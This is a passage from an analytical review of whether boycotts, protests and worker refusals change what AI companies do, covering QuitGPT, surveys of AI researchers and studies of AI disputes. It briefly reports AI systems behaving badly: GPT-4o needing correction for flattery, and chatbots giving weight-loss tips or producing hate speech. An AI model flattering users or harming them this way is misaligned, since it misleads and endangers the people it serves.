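### The boycott calls of 2026

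The two most prominent calls to boycott generative AI as a whole came in June and September. *Intelectuais franceses denunciam a IA por buscar rebaixar o ser humano* (Araújo, 2026) reports that *Le Monde* published the French appeal. Its signatories included winners of the Goncourt literary prize and former ministers, and they said they would not wait for legislators to act. Clubic reported that they worried about AI's effects on people's thinking and about emotional dependence on chatbots. The magazine later noted that search engines, phones and televisions now include AI, so even committed boycotters may keep using it.

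On 9 September, Marcus called for a boycott after an Anthropic employee wrote that AI had more than a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade. Marcus thinks extinction is unlikely, but he fears catastrophes such as engineered diseases and attacks on infrastructure, and considers current models too unreliable to trust. He had lost faith that the US government would act, so he leaned towards a boycott as a last resort. He wanted companies to stop building untrustworthy AI, or at least stop deploying it, and to stop giving it access to the internet. Outsiders could check fairly easily whether companies had cut off internet access, but doing so would disable many of the companies' most profitable products.

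QuitGPT, which targets only ChatGPT, asks much less of its supporters. Resist and Unsubscribe, a related campaign against technology subscriptions, repeats QuitGPT's advice that the most effective boycotts were "narrow and easy". The card data in Egan and colleagues support this advice. Consumers differ a lot in how much they want AI at all, but they have much weaker preferences between providers and increasingly treat them as substitutes. It is therefore far easier to persuade people to switch from ChatGPT to Claude than to give up both.

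QuitGPT could also rally people around a dramatic event, OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent from the previous day on 28 February, the day after OpenAI announced the deal. The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows* reports that new downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13 per cent that day, while those of Claude rose by 51 per cent and overtook them for the first time. The timing leaves little doubt that the dispute caused the spike in uninstalls. But a one-day percentage rise does not show how many people left for good, and someone can delete the app and keep paying for a subscription.

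IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026) reports that QuitGPT claimed 1.5 million supporters by 5 March, about one for every 600 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. If all of them had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost $360 million a year, a small fraction of its revenue. The real loss was probably much smaller. A commenter on *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* pointed out that the campaign's counter seemed to include everyone who ticked any box on its website, and only one box said "I cancelled my subscription". The commenter also asked whether quitting the free version might save OpenAI money.

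Ordinary customer turnover makes it hard to detect the boycott's effect in subscription figures. Egan and colleagues found that the major AI providers kept only 20 to 45 per cent of their paying customers from one year to the next, and that switching rose when companies released new models. Their data end in April 2026, too early to show any effect of the French appeal or of Marcus's. Caswell (2026) reports in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* that QuitGPT was still campaigning in June as OpenAI considered selling shares to the public. A boycott could matter more at such a time if it worried investors.

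OpenAI did change its policy during the protest. On 2 March Altman admitted that the company had rushed the Pentagon deal, which had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He also announced new wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans. This is the best evidence that the boycott won a safeguard, since the change came within days of the uninstalls. However, journalists, legal experts and OpenAI employees were also criticising the contract then, and the company kept the deal.

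App downloads and card payments can't show whether a boycott changed how ChatGPT behaves. Finding out would require training one model with the departed users' ratings and conversations and another without them, and only OpenAI has the data to do that. If the people who left cared more than others about surveillance or war, their absence could make the remaining feedback less critical, even if the boycott improved the contract.

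Users who stayed and complained have had a more visible effect on the product. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people demanded the old model back. Some had built their work around it and found its replacement less creative and less reliable, according to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026). Altman soon restored GPT-4o for paying users and promised a version of ChatGPT with more of the personality they had liked. The campaigners' demand was simple, OpenAI could meet it almost at once, and many of them were paying customers who could threaten to cancel. OpenAI had already had to correct GPT-4o for flattery, so people worried about emotional dependence on chatbots would probably not see its return as a safeguard. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, and its defenders resumed their campaign. *The User Side of AI Model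 Lifecycles* (2026) records that by then some were also asking for formal recognition of the bonds people form with AI.

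## What comparisons across many cases and surveys show

ChatGPT users got GPT-4o back for a while by complaining, but one success does not show how often complaints work or whether refusing to use the product would have worked better. Several groups of researchers have looked for patterns in how dozens of disputes ended. Others have asked AI researchers and technology workers what they would refuse to do.

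### Forty-three disputes over AI

Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 disputes between organisations that build or use AI and people who objected. They found 87 candidates by searching a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "lawsuit" and "strike", and by adding cases from news reports and two earlier studies. They kept a case only if identifiable people had taken concrete action and made a specific demand of an identifiable organisation, and they stopped adding cases when further ones revealed nothing new. One researcher coded every case and two others each checked half. They disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the first coder had missed some evidence, and settled those by finding more sources.

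The organisations usually resisted. Pi and colleagues sorted their responses into six kinds.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions |
| Deny or play down the harm | An executive of an American eating-disorder charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot |
| Restrict who can complain, or where | The facial recognition company Clearview AI argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it because it was based in New York |
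| Defend the system | The British prime minister, Boris Johnson, called an algorithm that graded students "robust" and "dependable" |
| Keep information secret | Idaho claimed that its formula for setting disabled people's care budgets was a trade secret |
| Concede a little, or delay | Amazon appealed against a French fine for monitoring its workers and continued the monitoring |

The researchers then identified five factors that helped or hindered the people who objected:

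- Whether they could show a concrete harm and trace it to a particular organisation's decision.
- Whether they formed a coalition and attracted publicity.
- How much it would cost the organisation to give way, and whether it had a workable alternative.
- Whether a court or regulator could enforce a decision.
- How they framed the problem, for example as a denial of due process instead of a technical fault.

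Strength in one factor did not make up for weakness in another. European regulators fined Clearview a total of €95.7 million, but the company largely avoided paying because it had no office or assets in Europe. In the Idaho dispute, the most important factor changed over time. People whose care budgets the state had cut sued in 2012, and when the state claimed trade secrecy, they argued that it had denied them a fair chance to challenge the cuts. They won a settlement in 2017 that required a new system, and from then on they needed enforcement more than proof. In 2025 a court held the state in contempt for its delays, and the state had still not finished the required work in 2026.

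Pi and colleagues highlight four disputes that ended within a year. In summer 2020 the British government withdrew a grading algorithm that had lowered nearly 40 per cent of A-level results, and used teachers' assessments instead. That December Stanford's hospital dropped an algorithm that had left frontline doctors out of the first round of Covid-19 vaccinations. An eating-disorder charity suspended its chatbot after it gave users weight-loss tips, and the South Korean company Scatter Lab suspended one that produced hate speech. In each case people could already see the harm and knew who was responsible, and the organisation had an easy alternative.

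By contrast, three disputes stalled despite wide publicity: a campaign against facial recognition on São Paulo's metro, the Google employees' protests over Project Nimbus, and the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI training. The critics were mostly trying to prevent future harm, and their demands threatened a large investment, a binding contract or the whole industry's business plans.

This explanation is plausible, but the four quick disputes are chosen examples. The paper's data list 13 disputes that ended in the year they began, including three that achieved little or nothing: a campaign against facial recognition in Hyderabad, an activist's 30-day hunger strike against Anthropic, and the pause letter itself. A dispute can end quickly because the organisation concedes or because it ignores the demand. The sample is also unsuitable for estimating a success rate, partly because it drew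 on earlier studies of AI harms and discontinued systems.

### How much of this concerns refusal

Most of the people in these 43 disputes could not have abstained. A student cannot opt out of a national grading system, and a disabled person in Idaho who refused the state's formula would have lost their state-funded care. They complained, protested or sued instead, so the findings about traceable harm and enforcement come almost entirely from complaints and lawsuits.

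Only three cases, the Hollywood strikes, Maven and Nimbus, centre on workers who refused or threatened to refuse to work. Even in Maven and Nimbus, the two Google cases, workers mainly wrote letters and protested. Workers won important concessions in Hollywood and over Maven but not over Nimbus, which fits the finding that the cost of giving way matters. That cost should matter for refusals in general, because a refusal works by making it more expensive for an organisation to continue. But three cases are too few to separate the effect of refusing from the other differences between them.

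The study's rules for choosing cases also excluded both options critics usually choose between. They left out people who quietly turn down a job, because those people make no demand, and critics who cooperate with a developer by helping to design a product or giving feedback. The study therefore compares ways of confronting an organisation, and does not show whether confrontation achieves more than cooperation.

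### Why organisations abandon AI systems

Another approach is to examine why AI projects ended. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched a public repository of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 cases in which an organisation had abandoned a system. They also collected 17 cases by surveying people who build or manage AI. In 12 of these, the organisation had stopped the project. In the other five, it had continued although the respondent thought it should have stopped. The table shows how many cases involved each kind of reason, and a case could involve several.

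| Reason | Public cases (91) | Practitioners' cases (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or protest from people affected, staff or others | 45 | 8 |
| Law and regulation | 37 | 1 |
| Technical problems during development | 23 | 14 |
| Priorities and politics within the organisation | 10 | 9 |
| Lack of money, skills or time | 4 | 9 |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures for some of the public cases, but the discrepancies are too small to affect the contrast between the columns. The public cases come from a repository that collects controversies, and 85 per cent of its abandoned systems were already in use, so reading those cases alone would give the impression that ethical objections end most abandoned AI projects. The practitioners mostly described projects that ran into trouble before launch, often because they lacked good data or because buying a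 product was cheaper. Seventeen cases from volunteers can't establish how common each reason is, but they do show that the public record leaves out a lot.

These results suggest that critics may do better by raising a project's costs than by persuading its managers that it is wrong. Good engineers may also have quietly declined to join some of the projects that ended for lack of skills.

Abandonment is often temporary. Chappidi and Singh had to discard many cases because the organisation had brought the system back or moved it elsewhere. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept running them in Pittsburgh. Several practitioners expected their employers to revive a project once there was more time or staff. A refusal that works by making a project too expensive may therefore stop working when costs fall, and AI costs have been falling quickly.

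### Open letters and the threat behind them

Technology workers have more opportunity to refuse than most of the people in the 43 disputes. In *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*, Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022) examined an archive of tech workers' collective actions, drawn mainly from English-language news. They counted 150 separate actions up to 2021 that concerned ethics. Of these, 73 were letters or petitions, 13 rallies or similar gatherings, and 11 short protest strikes. The archive contained no strike by a majority of a company's workers.

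One of the successful campaigns was a true refusal. In December 2016, after Donald Trump had talked of a database of Muslims in the United States, technology workers circulated a pledge not to help build one and gathered 2,843 signatures. Google, Apple, Microsoft and other large companies then made similar promises, and the new administration did not pursue the plan. The workers named a specific project and acted before any company had a contract for it. But because the registry was only a proposal, it is hard to know whether the government would have built it without the pledge.

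In 2017 and 2018 some campaigns succeeded with support from only 1 to 3 per cent of a company's staff. Boag and colleagues think these companies were afraid of losing talented recruits, then learned they could wait for the bad publicity to pass. In 2019 hundreds of employees of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, asked it to end a contract with the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE. More than 700 outside programmers supported them, but the site had tens of millions of users, and GitHub kept the contract. The labour organiser Jane McAlevey, whose work Boag and colleagues draw on, argues that workers generally need more power to win concessions that cost their employer more.

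A small group can have that power if everyone else's work depends on theirs. McAlevey's example is an American pork factory where the workers who unloaded the pigs could halt the whole production line. Boag and colleagues compare these workers to the nine Google engineers who refused to build the air gap, but they add that news reports suggested the feature was not very difficult and Google could easily have found other people to build it. If so, the engineers were influential because colleagues and managers respected them, and the episode supports the prediction about scarce skills less strongly than it first appears to.

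A former employee describes a similar plan in *why i left google deepmind*, an account of trying to end Google's own contracts with ICE in early 2026. The writer first reasoned that Google's chief executive might listen if about ten engineers who were hard to replace were ready to leave, and then that Jeff Dean alone might be enough. Dean, Google's chief scientist, had criticised ICE in public. But the writer also saw that a chief scientist cannot keep getting results by threatening to quit. The people with the most leverage may save it for other disputes, or value their influence inside the company too much to risk it.

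Boag and colleagues acknowledge that the archive lists single actions rather than whole campaigns and often omits how many people took part. The archive can show that letters are common, but not how much a particular letter or walkout contributed to a result.

### What experienced activists expect to work

Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, also counted individual acts such as resignations and leaks. A search of American newspapers for worker activism at Google and Microsoft returned 11,859 articles, of which 154 were relevant and described 153 actions. These included 33 leaks to the press, 33 quiet internal protests such as petitions, and 25 lawsuits. Resignations and public protests appeared only after 2015. Most of the actions did not concern what the companies built. The most common cause was working conditions, with 43 actions, while war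 and the treatment of Palestinians together accounted for 22.

Abdalla then asked current and recent employees who had taken part in such actions to compare 37 possible tactics. They saw four tactics at a time and chose the ones they thought would have the most and the least impact. A tactic's score is the share of its appearances in which people chose it as having the most impact, minus the share in which they chose it as having the least. For example, a tactic that appeared eight times and was chosen as having the most impact five times and the least once would score (5 − 1)/8, or 0.5. They rated risk in the same way.

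Tactics that the raters thought riskier also tended to score higher for impact. The correlation was 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect match, and 0.65 for immediate impact. Strikes and disruptive protests at work scored high on both risk and impact. Resigning was an exception, ranking second for risk among the eight groups of tactics but in the lower half for impact. The raters thought that resigning in open protest was much more effective than leaving quietly, and only slightly riskier. They gave the lowest impact scores to working slowly or obstructively, which resembles the secret sabotage that Glover warned against.

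These scores measure the beliefs of eight employee activists, only five of whom rated the full set. Their answers were very consistent, but people who share a political outlook can agree and still be wrong. These employees may also assume that a dangerous tactic must be powerful, or want to believe that their own sacrifices achieved something. The correlation does not show that taking more risk produces more change. The low score for resigning is more persuasive because it runs against those biases.

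### Radical flanks

Abdalla argues that technology workers need a "radical flank", a group with more extreme aims or tactics than the rest of a movement. The hypothesis is that such a group makes moderates more effective, because moderates look reasonable by comparison and opponents would rather deal with them. If this holds for AI, people who refuse to use the technology at all could help those who negotiate over safeguards, even if nobody grants the refusers' own demands.

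There is some evidence that radical groups increase support for moderate ones. The sociologist Herbert Haines found in 1984 that moderate American civil rights organisations received more money from outside donors as other groups became more radical. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested the idea in two online experiments with 2,772 people, who read about campaigns for animal rights or against climate change. People supported a moderate group more if they had also read about a radical one.

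But the same experiments suggest that most people who refuse AI would not have this effect. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, made the moderates more popular, while radical aims did not. Someone who calls for the end of generative AI and peacefully declines to use it has a radical aim but no radical tactics. The experiments also measured public sympathy, which may not lead a company to concede anything.

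Evidence from real conflicts is less favourable to the hypothesis. Chenoweth and Schock (2015) compared 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns against governments and found that armed groups fighting for the same cause did not help them succeed. The armed groups may have hurt them indirectly, since fewer people joined campaigns that had an armed flank. Abdalla calls the research mixed and cites a study by Elizabeth Tompkins that found violent flanks brought more repression but did not necessarily prevent progress. A radical flank can also discredit everyone who shares its cause. Companies could more easily dismiss a request for better safeguards if they could associate it with sabotage.

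None of this research concerned AI, and much of it concerned violence, which is very different from turning down a job. The hypothesis suggests that refusers could have indirect influence, but it isn't a good reason to expect that they will.

### Who says they would refuse

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey ran in September and October 2019, and 524 of the 3,030 people contacted answered at least part of it. Fifty-eight per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20 per cent for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6 per cent for military logistics.

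The survey then asked opponents what they would do if their own organisation took on the work. Among opponents of autonomous weapons, 75 per cent said they would avoid working on the project, and 42 per cent (31 per cent of everyone asked about these weapons) said they would resign or threaten to. Fewer than 1 per cent of the opponents said they would do nothing.

These answers are now seven years old, and they probably overstate what people would have done even then. It is easier to say in a survey that you would resign than to do it. Respondents were also more likely than nonrespondents to work at universities, where few would ever face the choice. Only about a dozen of Google's tens of thousands of employees resigned over Maven, a far smaller share than said in the survey that they would resign, though the two figures are not directly comparable because the Maven contract was not for autonomous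 weapons.

A smaller survey at about the same time found less hostility to military work in general. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, asked 160 AI professionals about projects for the Pentagon. Most were positive or neutral, according to Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020). CSET found that about 40 per cent would be more willing to do such work if it came with stronger commitments to safety and privacy, so for them refusal is at least partly conditional.

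Newer evidence is more limited. Bowne found little research, beyond accounts of single cases, on whether ethical concerns deter AI companies from defence work. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) examines how computer science students in Canada and the United States look for jobs. It asks a better question by separating students who would avoid only the teams that directly supply the military from those who would avoid any company with a military contract. The difference matters because a company can easily accommodate someone who only wants a different team, and may not need to change its plans. The study also asks students what they think most other graduates believe. Objectors who wrongly assume they are alone may never organise a joint refusal, which would have more influence.

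### Whether objectors disappear from the workforce

The 2019 survey allows a rough estimate of the largest selection effect that resignations could have. If the 42 per cent of opponents who spoke of resigning made up 31 per cent of all respondents, then about 74 of every 100 researchers opposed work on autonomous weapons. Suppose an organisation with 100 such researchers took on the work and all 31 who spoke of resigning left. Of the remaining 69, 43 would be opponents, or 62 per cent. If the organisation then hired 31 people with no objection, the share would fall to 43 per cent. It would have lost many of its most determined critics but would still employ many people who disliked the project.

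Real departures have been far smaller. If a dozen of the roughly 3,000 Google employees who signed the Maven letter resigned, the share of signatories in the company barely changed. Objectors were still there eight years later. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies signed a letter in early 2026 urging their employers to resist the Pentagon's pressure for looser limits on military AI. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reported that in October several people told the BBC they had recently resigned from Google DeepMind over military uses of its technology. Signature counts cannot show whether critics have become a smaller share of the staff, or whether the people who left were the best able to organise the others.

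Some selection probably happens before anyone is hired. CSET found that people whose employers had Pentagon contracts felt more positive about such work. Objectors may avoid these employers or leave them, as the selection argument predicts. But people may also come to approve of military work after seeing it firsthand, or adjust their opinions to suit their jobs, which is closer to what Elmore fears. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to survey the same people before they joined, while they worked there and after they left.

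The number of objectors matters less if they keep quiet. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a study in which AI workers held back safety concerns because they feared for their reputations. One news report is weak evidence of how common this is. If it is common, several silent critics could leave a company without reducing the pressure on it, and those who stay to influence the company may have less influence than they intended.

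### Missing cases and missing comparisons

Studies that rely on news reports can give a badly wrong estimate of how often refusal works. Suppose that workers refuse 100 projects and succeed in changing 10 of them. If journalists report eight of the successes and 16 of the 90 failures, a researcher will find 24 cases and conclude that a third of refusals succeed, when the true figure is a tenth. Studies could also underestimate the success rate, because a company that drops a plan after several engineers decline to work on it has no reason to announce this. The size of the problem is hard to judge, but Abdalla found an overlap of only about 40 per cent with the archive that Boag and colleagues used, even though both searches looked for the same kind of event and relied on news coverage.

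Even a complete list of cases would not show how much influence refusal has, because people choose when to refuse. Refusal will look more effective than it is if workers refuse when they can see that managers are already wavering, and less effective than it is if they refuse only after every complaint has failed, since they then face the most stubborn managers. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would assign some critics at random to refuse and others to stay involved.

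Researchers could run smaller tests, though nobody could ethically or practically order engineers to resign at random. Candidates who had already decided to turn down a recruiter could agree to be randomly assigned to give an ethical reason or not, and researchers could check whether the reason reached anyone with the power to act on it. Researchers could also compare companies whose employees happened to learn of a controversial contract shortly before it was signed with those whose employees learned shortly afterwards. If refusals have more influence while a company can still walk away, the first group should cancel or change more of its contracts.
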